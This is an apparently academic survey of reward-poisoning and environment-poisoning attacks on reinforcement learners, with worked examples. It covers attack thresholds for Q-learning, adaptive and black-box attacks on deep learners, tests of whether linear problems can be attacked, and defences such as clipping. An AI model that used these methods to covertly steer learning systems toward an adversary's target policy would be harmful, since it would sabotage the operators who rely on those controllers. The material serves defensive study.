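This example uses the two-state tank again, with a discount factor of 0.9, but a minute of idling in a cold tank now earns −1.1 instead of 0. Someone occasionally refills the tank with cold water, so the agent has endless chances to learn, and the Q-learning update ignores the refills. Heating a cold tank still has a Q-value of 9. Idling for a minute before heating has a Q-value of −1.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7, so the gap between the two actions is 2. The adversary wants the agent to idle when the tank is cold.

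Adding Δ to every reward raises every Q-value by Δ + 0.9Δ + 0.81Δ + …, or 10Δ. In general the rise is Δ/(1 − γ), and no other pattern of alterations produces a larger rise in the long run. To prove this, Zhang and colleagues compare the attacked agent with an imaginary agent that takes the same actions in the same states but always receives r + Δ. If both start from the same table, the imaginary agent's entries never fall below the attacked agent's, because each of its updates uses a reward at least as high. The imaginary agent's rewards follow a fixed rule, so its entries converge to the true Q-values plus Δ/(1 − γ). The same argument with r − Δ gives the lower limit. Both limits assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and that its step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

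With Δ = 0.05, the Q-value of heating cannot end up below 8.5, and that of idling cannot end up above 7.5. The two limits meet at 8 when Δ = 0.1. So when Δ is below 0.1, the agent eventually learns to heat a cold tank whatever the adversary does.

With more states there are two such thresholds. Let g be the smallest gap in Q-value between the best and second-best action in any state. The agent learns the correct policy everywhere when Δ is below (1 − γ)·g/2. Let G be the largest gap, among the target states, between the best action and the best one that the target policy allows. When Δ is below (1 − γ)·G/2, the agent's policy from some step on always differs from the target in at least one target state. Between the two thresholds, an adversary may be able to make the agent learn a wrong policy, but not the whole target policy.

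### How large an alteration is enough

The adversary can always enforce the target policy if Δ is above (1 + γ)·G/2, which for the tank is 1.9 × 2/2 = 1.9. It first chooses the Q-values it wants the agent to learn. In the target states, it raises the Q-values of target actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowers those of all other actions by the same amount. It then calculates the reward for each action as the action's Q-value minus γ times the best Q-value that follows. The first term changes by at most Δ/(1 + γ) and the second by at most γ times that, so no reward changes by more than Δ.

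In the tank example, a Δ just above 1.9 raises the Q-value of idling when the tank is cold from 7 to just over 8 and lowers that of heating from 9 to just under 8. The tank is still cold a minute after idling, so the reward for idling must be 8 − 0.9 × 8 = 0.8, or 1.9 more than the true reward. The reward for heating must be 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1, or 1 less than the true reward. These alterations depend only on the state and the action, so the agent faces a fixed set of rewards and converges to the Q-values the adversary chose.

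The theorems leave the range of Δ from 0.1 to 1.9 undecided, but the tank problem is small enough to calculate the threshold directly, and it is 1. Suppose the adversary adds 1 to the reward for idling in a cold tank and subtracts 1 from every other reward. The right temperature then earns 0, heating earns −1 and idling earns −0.1. Heating is worth −1 in total, and idling for ever is worth 10 × (−0.1), also −1, so any larger Δ makes idling the better choice. If Δ is below 1, idling for ever is worth at most 10·(Δ − 1.1), which is less than the lowest value the adversary can give to heating, 9 − 10Δ.

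The lower threshold is too low because its derivation assumes that the adversary can change the two Q-values independently. An agent that idles now may heat a minute later, so lowering the value of heating also lowers the value of idling. The upper threshold is too high because the attack used to derive it changes rewards only in the cold state, whereas the attack that needs smaller reward changes also makes the right temperature less attractive.

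For a single target state, the upper threshold is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the lower one, which is 19 times at a discount factor of 0.9 and 199 times at 0.99. The range left undecided by the theorems is therefore widest for agents that give more weight to future rewards. Zhang and colleagues note that an optimisation problem published by Huang and Zhu in 2019 gives the smallest sufficient Δ for attacks that ignore the agent's table. As a defence, they suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise all the thresholds tenfold, but this helps only if the adversary's limit does not rise with the rewards.

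### Luring the agent to the right state

An attack can be feasible and still take a very long time. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with five states in a row. The goal is at the right end, and each run starts in the state next to it. Every move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal adds 1. The best policy is always to move right. The target policy differs only at the left end, where the adversary wants the agent to keep trying to move left, which leaves it in place. The gap there is about 0.139, so the lower threshold is 0.0069 and the upper one is 0.132.

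An adversary who ignores the agent's table has to choose one fixed set of altered rewards. For the agent to eventually learn the target policy, those rewards must favour moving right everywhere except at the left end. The agent soon learns to move right, and then reaches the left end only by accident. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it moves left about once in 20 steps, and Zhang and colleagues' recursion gives an average wait of 8,040 steps before it first reaches the left end. One more state in the chain would raise the wait to about 153,000 steps.

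The general upper bound on how long this non-adaptive attack takes is the fifth power of the time the agent needs to try every action in every state, and that time can grow exponentially with the number of states. An upper bound does not prove that every non-adaptive attack is slow, but the chain shows why the delay is real in at least some problems.

An adversary who watches the Q-table can change which actions it rewards as the agent learns. The Fast Adaptive Attack first makes moving left attractive in every state, which brings the agent to the left end within a few steps, and teaches it to walk into the wall there. The attack then teaches the agent to move right again in the other states, one at a time from left to right. If the agent had first learned to move right in the second state from the left, it could have reached the left end only by chance.

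At each step, this adversary adds just enough reward to give the action it wants the highest value in that state, or subtracts just enough to push an unwanted action's value below that of the wanted one. Suppose an update with the unaltered reward would leave the wanted action's value at 0.1 and its rival's at 0.5. The adversary must then add slightly more than 0.4/α, where α is the step size. That is about 0.44 when α is 0.9 but 4 when α is 0.1, so an agent that learns in smaller steps is harder to steer this way.

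The proven limit on the cost of the adaptive attack is

k·S·A·H/(1 − ε) + (A/(1 − ε))·(A/ε)^k·D

where k is the number of target states, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the longest possible run. D is the longest expected journey between two states when the agent takes the best route but still explores. With two actions and ε = 0.1, each extra target state multiplies the second term by 20. The cost is therefore polynomial in the number of states only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of that number, and only if D and H are polynomial too. Zhang and colleagues show that D is polynomial in grid worlds, where the agent can retrace its steps. A plant with states that are hard to reach even on purpose might not qualify. The theorem also assumes that Δ is large enough never to restrict the adversary. In the five-state chain, simulation put that size at 1, as much as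 the reward for reaching the goal.

The experiments used a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 0.1, and averages over 1,000 runs of 100,000 steps:

| Attack on the five-state chain | Δ | Average number of steps off target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive construction | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack | 1 | 30.4 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack improved by deep reinforcement learning | 1 | 13 |

The first figure is not far above the 8,040 steps that the agent needs to reach the left end by accident. The difference in Δ explains little of the contrast, because a limit of 1 improved the best non-adaptive attacks only slightly. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones. Both kinds still succeeded, although 0.1 is below the upper threshold of 0.132. The theorems require the agent's step size to shrink, and here it stayed at 0.9, but the bounds should still hold because the chain's moves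 and rewards are not random.

With Δ = 2 and chains of 3 to 12 states, the number of steps needed by the best non-adaptive attack grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain, while the number needed by the adaptive attacks grew linearly. The target policy in these chains specifies an action for every state except the goal, so the condition of few target states does not hold and the formula greatly overestimates the number of steps. For five states it gives more than 350,000, compared with the 30 measured.

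For the improved attack, Zhang and colleagues trained a second reinforcement learner whose environment is the victim and whose actions are the alterations δ. On its own, this learner did not impose all the target actions in any of four tests, probably because it could not find the rarely visited states. It did better when it started from the hand-made Fast Adaptive Attack and learned corrections to it. On a 10 × 10 grid with one of the two target policies, it then needed about 500 steps, compared with about 1,000 for the Fast Adaptive Attack alone.

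### Attacking a learner without knowing it

Few adversaries could read a victim's Q-table. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider an adversary who knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm and sees only states, actions and rewards. The adversary faces a series of learners that tackle the same task one after another, as a fleet of vehicles might. The attack cost here is the per-step average of the size of the alteration plus a fixed penalty whenever a learner departs from the target policy.

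The adversary uses the first few learners to explore. It replaces their rewards with coin flips, 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever they do. An efficient learner then has to try every action many times. If it neglected one, it could not tell whether that action was slightly better or slightly worse than the others, and it would choose badly in one of those cases. Meanwhile, the adversary records the true rewards and the movements between states, and works out which environments are consistent with them.

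Once that set is small enough, the adversary starts attacking the remaining learners. It leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged and penalises all other actions enough to make the target policy best in every environment still in the set. In the tank, idling for ever has a value of −11 and heating has a value of 9, so the penalty on heating must exceed 20. That is more than ten times the 1.9 needed by the earlier construction, but the adversary applies it only when the agent heats, whereas the earlier construction has to keep adding 1.9 for every minute of idling.

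Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the average cost tends to zero as the number of learners and the length of each learner's run grow. The theorem requires each learner's rate of mistakes to fall towards zero, which rules out the agent above with its constant 10% of random actions. It also requires every policy to visit every state with positive probability. In the five-state chain, an agent that always moves right never visits the left end, so the theorem excludes the situation in which the non-adaptive attack was slowest.

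### Deep reinforcement learning

A deep reinforcement learner replaces the table with a neural network, because its states may be camera images or the joint angles of a robot. Zhang and colleagues tested one such learner on balancing a pole on a moving cart. The agent had already learned to keep the pole up for the full 200 steps. Their adversary made its performance collapse faster than subtracting 1.1 from each reward did. To keep the problem manageable, they froze all but the last layer of the network.

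Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, attacked learners that adjust a policy directly instead of learning Q-values. Their adversary trains an imitation of the victim, predicts how much each batch of altered data would change the victim, and saves its limited attacks for the batches that would change it most. In two simple simulated tasks, the attack taught agents to always go to the right. Even in the black-box version, the adversary has to know which learning algorithm the victim uses.

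Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed that requirement, but only for attacks that lower performance. A year later Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did the same for a chosen target policy. Their method is very simple. The adversary subtracts

Δ × (distance between the agent's action and the target action)

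from each reward, with distances scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For actions such as "left" and "right", the distance is 0 or 1. The adversary has to know the target policy but needs no model of the environment and no memory of past steps.

They tested random target policies and also "expert" ones, which perform as well as a good learner would. An adversary might prefer an expert policy with one unwanted habit, because the operator would see nothing wrong with the overall performance. The distances below are averages over the whole of training:

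| Simulated task | Target policy | Δ | Distance without attack | Distance under attack | Average alteration per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) | Random | 5 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Acrobot | Expert | 5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | Random | 5 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| CartPole | Expert | 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | Random | 20 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
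| Hopper | Expert | 20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | Random | 30 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Walker2d | Expert | 30 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

The attack moved every agent towards its target, though some remained well short of it. The alterations were large enough that an operator who checked for impossible reward values would notice them. In CartPole, a balanced pole earns a reward of 1 per step, but the largest alteration was 5, and with the expert target even the average alteration was more than 1. The method also does not provide a way to find a large enough Δ in advance. When Δ was too small, the agents behaved almost as if they were not under attack.

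Xu and Singh also let the adversary's total budget run out during training. After that, the agents drifted away from the target only slowly in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, and in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Unaltered rewards can correct an agent's value estimates only for the actions it tries, and by then the agents seldom tried anything but the target actions, whose rewards had never been altered. A rival attack that also added a bonus to target actions used up its budget early, and the agents moved away from its target sooner because the bonus had disappeared.

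### What has followed

Later work has extended these attacks on unknown and deep learners to other settings. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, let the adversary alter transitions between states as well as rewards, and tested the attack in a maze. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, covers reward attacks on stored data, on teams of agents and on language models trained with human feedback. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) considers an adversary who reverses or shrinks a wireless network controller's reward whenever the controller has been doing well.

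One defence is a more robust learning algorithm. In the doctoral thesis *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking*, Zhang (2021) shows a HalfCheetah agent that an attack has fooled into running backwards, next to one with a more robust algorithm that still runs forwards. A simpler defence is to clip rewards to their natural range. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) found that clipping defeats earlier backdoor attacks that rely on huge rewards, but not their own attack, which also alters recorded observations and actions.

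Without clipping, an adversary can steer a Q-learning agent by altering very few rewards. Q-learning with shrinking step sizes averages the rewards it receives, so in the long run, changing one reward in a hundred by 200 has the same effect as changing all of them by 2. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) uses this to show that the error can be arbitrarily large. In its example, moving left earns a reward of d, moving right earns −d, and what follows is equally good either way. If d is 1 and the adversary replaces 1% of the rewards, false values of −100 for left and +100 for right are enough to reverse the agent's choice.

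Their remedy stores the rewards received for each action in each state, pulls extreme values in to a calculated limit, and then averages them. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, extend it to an agent that visits one state at a time. With more data, the error in the Q-values shrinks to a floor proportional to the square root of the share of altered rewards, so quadrupling that share doubles the floor. They prove that no algorithm can avoid a floor of that order.

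The guarantee holds when an adversary alters fewer than half of the rewards, by any amount, but not when it alters all of them, even slightly. It also assumes that the agent gathers its data with a fixed policy, so an adversary cannot steer it from state to state as the Fast Adaptive Attack does. An agent that controls a plant with the policy it is learning lacks that protection, so its designer would first want to know whether the task can be attacked at all. The thresholds of Zhang and colleagues settle this only for very small or very large alterations. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives an exact test that also covers the sizes in between, for a class of linear problems.

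## Which control problems resist reward poisoning

Some control problems can be attacked only with a large total alteration to the rewards, even when the learner has no defence. The thresholds for Q-learning assumed an adversary who could alter every reward indefinitely, but only by a limited amount each time. The work in this section instead measures an attack by the total size of its alterations. A problem is attackable if that total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average per episode tends to zero. An episode is a run with a fixed number of steps, after which the plant returns to a starting state.

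### Rewards that must stay between 0 and 1

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies learners whose rewards always lie between 0 and 1. The adversary can report any reward in that range, but only when the learner takes an action other than the target action. A successful attack makes the learner take the target action almost all the time, so altering the reward for that action would require tampering in nearly every episode.

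The counterexample has two states, A and B, and episodes of two steps. At each step the learner can stay in its current state or switch to the other.

| State | Reward for staying | Reward for switching |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 |

The target policy is always to stay, which earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 when starting from A. A learner that switches to B and then stays there earns 0.6 at the second step, and the adversary can't alter this reward because staying is the target action in B too. The adversary can cut the reward for switching to 0 but no lower. Switching and then staying therefore earns at least 0.6 in total, so a learner that maximises reward will prefer it to the target policy.

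If the adversary could report a reward of −0.2 for switching, the detour would earn only 0.4 and the attack would work. Rangi and colleagues prove that when rewards have no limits, an adversary can impose any target policy by altering rewards alone. Against a learner whose regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, the total change to the rewards grows at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The adversary does not need to know the plant, because it estimates the average rewards during the attack and makes the penalty for each deviation larger than anything the learner could gain in the rest of the episode. Clipping rewards to their natural range, which stops some backdoor attacks, can therefore also prevent an adversary from imposing certain policies.

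This protection can be weak. In the example, the detour beats the target policy by only 0.1. Suppose the adversary ignores the restriction and lowers the reward for staying in B at the second step from 0.6 to 0.49. The target policy is then the best one, and the adversary has changed the reward by 0.11 in each episode that starts in B. If one episode in a hundred starts there, the average change is about 0.001 per episode. This average never tends to zero, so the problem still counts as resistant, but many adversaries could keep up such a small change. If every episode starts in A, a learner that follows the target policy never reaches B, and the average change tends to zero.

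### Adding control over actions

An adversary who can replace the learner's actions but not its rewards also fails in this example. When the learner tries to switch from A to B, the adversary can either let the command through, in which case the detour earns 1.6, or keep the plant in A, in which case the learner earns 0.5, the same as the target policy. The target policy can therefore at best tie with the detour.

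With control over both rewards and actions, the adversary can impose any policy whose actions all earn some reward. Whenever the learner chooses a different action, the adversary sends the target action to the plant and reports a reward of 0. Every deviation therefore appears to lead to the same state as the target action but earn no reward. For instance, "switching" appears to leave the plant in A and earn nothing, so the detour is worth 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the target policy.

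Each deviation therefore increases the learner's regret by at least the smallest reward that any target action earns. If that reward is 0.25 and the learner's regret over a million episodes is 1,000, the learner deviates at most 4,000 times. Rangi and colleagues count both the replaced actions and the size of the altered rewards, and again find a total that grows as the square root of the number of episodes. No attack whose total grows more slowly can succeed against every such learner, because an algorithm that Chen, Du and Jamieson published in 2021 withstands all such attacks.

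This attack requires no model of the plant, but the adversary must control the command and reward channels at the same time. A separate position sensor on a valve or motor would reveal that the plant had not received the learner's command.

### Three valve settings

Problems can also resist attack because the learner describes its actions with shared features. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) studies this in single-step problems. Each action has known numerical features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. All actions share the same unknown weights, so altering the reward for one action also changes what the learner expects from the others.

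Suppose a valve has a low setting with features (1, 0), a high setting with features (0, 1) and a middle setting with features (0.5, 0.5). If the true weights are 0.8 and 0.4, the reward is 0.8 for the low setting, 0.4 for the high setting and 0.6 for the middle setting. The adversary wants the learner to choose the middle setting. But whatever weights the learner learns, its reward estimate for the middle setting is the average of its estimates for the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

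LinUCB, a standard algorithm for such problems, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and picks the action with the highest total. In this example, the bonus for the middle setting is always smaller than the average of the other two bonuses. At least one of the other settings therefore always has a higher total, so LinUCB never picks the middle one, whatever rewards it receives.

The high setting has no such protection. The adversary can leave the high setting's reward at 0.4 and report 0 for the low setting and 0.2 for the middle one. These rewards fit weights of 0 and 0.4, and they make the high setting look best, 0.2 ahead of the middle one.

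The adversary can also impose the middle setting if each setting has its own feature, as in (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). It leaves the middle setting's reward at 0.6 and reports 0 for the other two. Wang and colleagues prove that with separate features, an adversary can impose any action with little total change to the rewards.

Removing an action can also make an attack possible. In one of their examples, the target action has features (0, 1) and a reward of 1, and the other two actions have features (1, 2) and (−1, 2). Keeping the target's reward at 1 requires the second weight to be 1. The other two rewards then add up to 4, so at least one is 2 or more and exceeds the target's. If the third action is removed, the adversary can use weights of −2 and 1, which keep the target's reward at 1 and reduce the other action's reward to 0.

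### The test for problems with several steps

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* extends this analysis to linear Markov decision processes. In these problems, every combination of state s and action a has a list of d features, φ(s,a), whose length as a vector is at most 1. At step h of an episode, the reward is

r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ_h

where θ_h is a list of weights. The probabilities of the next state are a mixture of d fixed distributions, with the features as the mixing proportions. The Q-values are then linear in the features too. The features themselves can be complicated functions, such as the outputs of a neural network. An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions also belongs to this class, with a separate feature for each combination of state and action.

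To test a target policy, one looks for false weights θ′_h that make the margin ε as large as possible under three constraints:

1. Q′(s, target action) ≥ Q′(s, a) + ε for every other action a
2. φ(s, target action)·θ′_h = φ(s, target action)·θ_h
3. The length of θ′_h is at most √d

Q′ is the Q-value under the false rewards. The first two constraints apply at every step, in every state the target policy can reach at that step. The problem is attackable for this target policy if and only if the largest possible ε is positive.

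The first constraint makes the target action look better than every alternative by at least ε. The second leaves the rewards on the target path unchanged, so the adversary does not have to alter any rewards while the learner follows the target policy. The third keeps the false rewards on a similar scale to the real ones. Ordinary optimisation software can solve the problem when there are finitely many states and actions, because each Q′ is a sum of expected future rewards and therefore linear in the false weights.

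For the middle valve setting, the second constraint requires the two weights to add up to 1.2. The larger weight is then at least 0.6, which equals the middle setting's reward, so the largest possible ε is 0. With separate features and false rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible ε is 0.6.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives a margin of −0.1 for the two-state example of Rangi and colleagues, assuming that episodes can start in either state and that false rewards cannot fall below 0. The third constraint on its own would allow a false reward of about −1.3 for switching, which would make the example attackable. Applying the test to a real controller therefore requires using the reward limits that the controller actually enforces.

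### Why the sign of the margin matters

If the margin is positive, the adversary reports the false rewards whenever the learner leaves the target policy. The learner then faces a fixed problem in which each deviation adds at least ε to its regret, so it deviates at most regret/ε times. If the learner is no-regret, meaning that its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, deviations become rarer and the average amount by which the adversary falsifies rewards per episode tends to zero.

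For the valve with separate features, suppose the learner's regret is the square root of the number of trials. In 10,000 trials, it deviates at most 167 times. Each alteration is at most 0.8, so the alterations total at most 133, or 0.013 per trial. Over a million trials, this bound falls to 0.0013 per trial.

This half of the proof has a weak point, because it calculates the value of a deviation as if the learner returned to the target policy immediately afterwards. If the deviation leads to states that the target policy never visits, the learner might get more reward there by taking other actions, and the three constraints do not rule this out. An adversary would have to check those states separately.

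The other half of the proof shows that one no-regret learner, LSVI-UCB, resists attack when the margin is negative. LSVI-UCB fits Q-values to the features by least squares and, like LinUCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose an attack succeeded while altering the rewards only slightly in total. Nearly all of the learner's data would then come from the target path, and the alterations would be too small to distort its estimates there, so those estimates would approach the true values. The learner would also keep choosing the target actions, even though the alternatives, which it has tried less often, tend to have larger bonuses. Its estimates would therefore supply false weights that satisfy the constraints with a margin of at least 0, which is impossible if the largest margin is negative. A separate, shorter argument covers a margin of exactly 0. For the middle valve setting, resistance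 follows directly from the fact that LinUCB does not pick it.

A problem counts as attackable only if every no-regret learner can be steered with little reward poisoning, so a negative margin guarantees just that some no-regret learner resists. The proof uses a modified LSVI-UCB whose penalty on large weights grows over time. An operator who wants the guarantee has to use this version, even though its guaranteed regret grows as the number of episodes to the power 3/4, faster than the square root that the standard version achieves.

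### An adversary who does not know the plant

So far the adversary has known the true weights, but Wang and colleagues also describe a two-stage attack for one that does not. In the first stage, the adversary falsifies all rewards to make the target action look best, while recording that action's true rewards. In the second, it uses those records to run the test. If the margin is positive, it then alters only the rewards of other actions, apart from one correction for the false rewards it gave the target action in the first stage.

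The total size of the adversary's changes to the rewards grows as the number of trials to the power 3/4 against LinUCB, and to the power 4/5 against Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to tolerate altered rewards. In simulations with 30 actions and 10,000 trials, the attack worked on both algorithms, and most of that total came in the first stage. The rewards shift between the stages, so a learner that looks for such shifts could detect the attack.

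For problems with several steps, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* also obtains an attack whose total poisoning grows as the 3/4 power of the number of episodes, under much stronger assumptions about the learner and the data. At that rate, running the attack for 10,000 times as many episodes reduces the average poisoning per episode only tenfold. If this method fails to find an attack, another method may still find one.

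Not knowing the problem can hinder an adversary more when the learner chooses several actions at once. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) describes one such problem, where an attack takes little tampering with rewards if the adversary knows the problem but much more if it does not.

### Experiments with learned features

Few real plants come with features that make them linear. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* applies the test to more realistic tasks using CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to produce features in which rewards and transitions are approximately linear. The training is partly random, so different runs on the same task produce different features, and the test can classify one set as attackable and another as resistant. The experiment used 100 sets of each kind for each of four simulated tasks. Getting enough of both required repeating the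 training, stopping some runs early and tuning the settings by hand.

A white-box adversary then attacked each learner for up to 20,000 episodes. The researchers checked whether the total cost fell below a straight line fitted to its early growth, and whether the learner ended up behaving as the adversary wanted. The table shows how often each outcome matched the test's prediction:

| Task and adversary's goal | Attackable: cost growth slowed | Attackable: goal reached | Resistant: cost growth did not slow | Resistant: goal not reached |
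|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (miss the destination) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| HalfCheetah (run backwards) | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar (climb the opposite hill) | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum (hold at 90 degrees) | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test's predictions were good, but the adversary still reached its goal in 7% to 12% of the cases labelled resistant. The FrozenLake goal is also easy to reach, since any learner that fails at its task counts as a success for the adversary. Early stopping can leave features so poor that the learner would struggle to learn the correct policy too, and resistance that comes from such poor features is of little use to an operator.

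The researchers also added random errors to artificial problems with 20 states and 5 actions. When the margin was more than 0.1 from zero, errors in the reward weights changed the verdict in at most 2% of cases. When it was closer to zero, the largest errors changed the verdict in 40% of cases. Errors in the transition probabilities never changed the verdict, but even small errors in the features often did.

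In the valve example, a small change in features can make the middle setting attackable. If its features were (0.51, 0.51) instead of (0.5, 0.5), it would earn 0.612. The adversary could make the other two settings appear to earn 0.6 each, so the middle setting would be attackable with a margin of 0.012. With features of (0.49, 0.49), the margin would be −0.012. A margin of 0.012 is barely enough for an attack, because the learner can deviate 50 times as often for the same regret as it could with a margin of 0.6.

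### Protection that depends on the learner's features

In the experiments, the same simulated robot was attackable with one set of features and resistant with another. The test therefore applies to the learner's representation of the plant, and if that representation is approximate, a guarantee may not hold for the plant itself.

Resistance can also come from an unwanted limitation in the controller. The two-feature valve controller never chooses the middle setting because it can't represent a reward that peaks there. If the real valve worked best in the middle, the controller would miss that setting even without an attack. Adding a third feature would fix this, but it would also let an attacker steer the controller to the middle setting. A deep reinforcement learner that keeps retraining its features could lose its protection in the same way during operation.

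The test also assumes that the adversary needs the target action to be the best one in every state that the target policy visits. Many adversaries would settle for less, so *When Can You Poison Rewards?* includes a version that allows several acceptable actions in each state, provided that all the resulting policies visit the same states. Policies that visit different states need separate tests. For example, an adversary who only wants to move the valve away from its low setting does not need the middle setting, because the high one is attackable. To rely on this kind of protection, an operator would have to test every policy that could do harm, not just the one an adversary seems most likely to want.

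## Teaching a policy by changing the environment

An adversary who cannot alter a controller's rewards may still be able to change the effects of the controller's actions. For example, if the adversary keeps a room from warming whenever the heater runs at high power, the controller will learn that high power is useless. Every reading and reward it receives is genuine, and what it learns is correct for the room as it now behaves.

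The method for choosing such changes comes from research on policy teaching, which began with cooperative aims. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives the examples of a teacher who offers gold stars for correct homework and parents who allow more television if their child comes straight home. They cannot dictate what the child does, but they can add incentives that change what the child chooses while pursuing its own rewards. Their budget for incentives is limited, and in this model they may not punish.

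Suppose the teacher already has a particular policy in mind. In *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), a linear program finds the cheapest incentives that satisfy, in every state,

value of the desired action ≥ value of any other action + ε

where ε is a small safety margin. The paper also proposes altering the available actions or the transition probabilities. Finding the best policy that a limited budget can buy is much harder than paying for a given one, because that problem is NP-hard.

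A teacher that does not know the pupil's rewards can guess rewards that fit the pupil's past behaviour, offer incentives that would work if the guess were right, and watch what happens. If the pupil does not behave as intended, the teacher can rule out that guess and many similar ones. Guessing the centre of the remaining possibilities eliminates at least 37% of them with each failure. In a simulated advertising network with up to 100 states, this procedure took about ten rounds. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extends it to pupils whose behaviour the teacher sees only in part and to targets that specify only some of the actions. An adversary could use the same procedure against a controller with unknown objectives, as long as it could watch the controller's policy and the controller replanned after each change.

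### A room with two heater settings

Suppose a controller chooses between a high and a low heater setting every ten minutes while a room is cold. The high setting warms the room by the next step with probability 0.8, and the low setting does so with probability 0.4. A warm room becomes cold again with probability 0.2 per step, and the controller chooses nothing while the room is warm. The controller earns a reward of 1 for each step that starts with the room warm and 0 for each step that starts with it cold.

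If a cold room warms up with probability p, the average reward per step is p/(p + 0.2). That is 0.8 for the high setting and about 0.67 for the low one, so the controller learns to use the high setting. Someone who wants the low setting to come out ahead by 0.1 has several options:

| Change | Size | When it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for using the low setting | 0.7 | Whenever the controller uses the low setting |
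| Lower reward for using the high setting | 1.17 | Whenever the controller uses the high setting |
| Higher reward for the low setting, lower rewards for the high setting and the warm room | 0.35 each | At every step |
| Smaller chance that the high setting warms the room | From 0.8 to 0.26 | Whenever the controller uses the high setting |

A building owner who wants to save electricity and an intruder who wants the occupants to be cold must satisfy the same inequality, but permission affects how often each has to act. The owner is permitted only to give bonuses for the low setting, and has to keep giving them for as long as the controller uses it. The intruder, who acts without permission, can penalise or sabotage the high setting and then has to act only when the controller tries it.

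### Finding the smallest change

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, turned policy teaching into an attack. Their adversary knows the plant's rewards and transition probabilities but not the agent's learning algorithm. It looks for the smallest change to the rewards, or to the transition probabilities, for which

average reward of the target policy ≥ average reward of every other policy + ε

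The size of a planned attack is usually measured by the largest change it makes for any single combination of state and action. For transition probabilities, the change is the sum of the absolute changes in each probability, so moving 0.54 of probability from "warm" to "cold" counts as 1.08.

The number of rival policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With two actions, there are 15 rivals for four states and about 10³⁰ for 100 states. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that checking the target policy's neighbours, the policies that choose a different action in exactly one state, is enough. With two actions, the number of neighbours equals the number of states, so there are 4 to check for four states and 100 for 100 states.

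To see why, take any rival that differs from the target in several states. The target is at least as good as this rival, because if no single change of action improves a policy, no combination of changes does either. The difference between their average rewards is a weighted sum of the gains from switching the rival to the target's action in each of those states. This sum is zero or more, so at least one of the switches does not lower the rival's average reward. Repeating this step never lowers the average reward and ends at a policy that differs from the target in only one state. That policy is a neighbour, so its average reward is at least ε below the target's, and the original rival's is no higher.

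For rewards, this makes the problem a convex one with linear constraints, and it always has a solution. If the adversary alters only the rewards for actions outside the target policy, the reward for each such action must fall by

(neighbour's average reward − target's average reward + ε) / (share of time the neighbour spends in that state)

or by nothing if this number is negative. In the heated room, this is (0.8 − 0.67 + 0.1)/0.2, or 1.17. The division by 0.2 is needed because a controller on the high setting finds the room cold only a fifth of the time, so the lower reward affects only a fifth of its steps. Rakhsha and colleagues also give a lower bound on the cost of any reward attack. For this room it is 0.35, exactly the size of the attack in the table that changes all three rewards.

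Changing the dynamics is harder to plan, because it also changes how often each policy visits each state. The general problem is not convex, so Rakhsha and colleagues solve it only approximately. The problem becomes easy again if the adversary doesn't change the effects of the target actions, because it then splits into a separate small problem for each of the other actions. The adversary makes each of those actions lead less often to valuable states and more often to poor ones.

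### When changing the dynamics is not enough

An attack on the dynamics can only change which states the controller reaches, so it works only if some states are better than others. If every state and action earns the same reward, all policies are equally good whatever the dynamics are.

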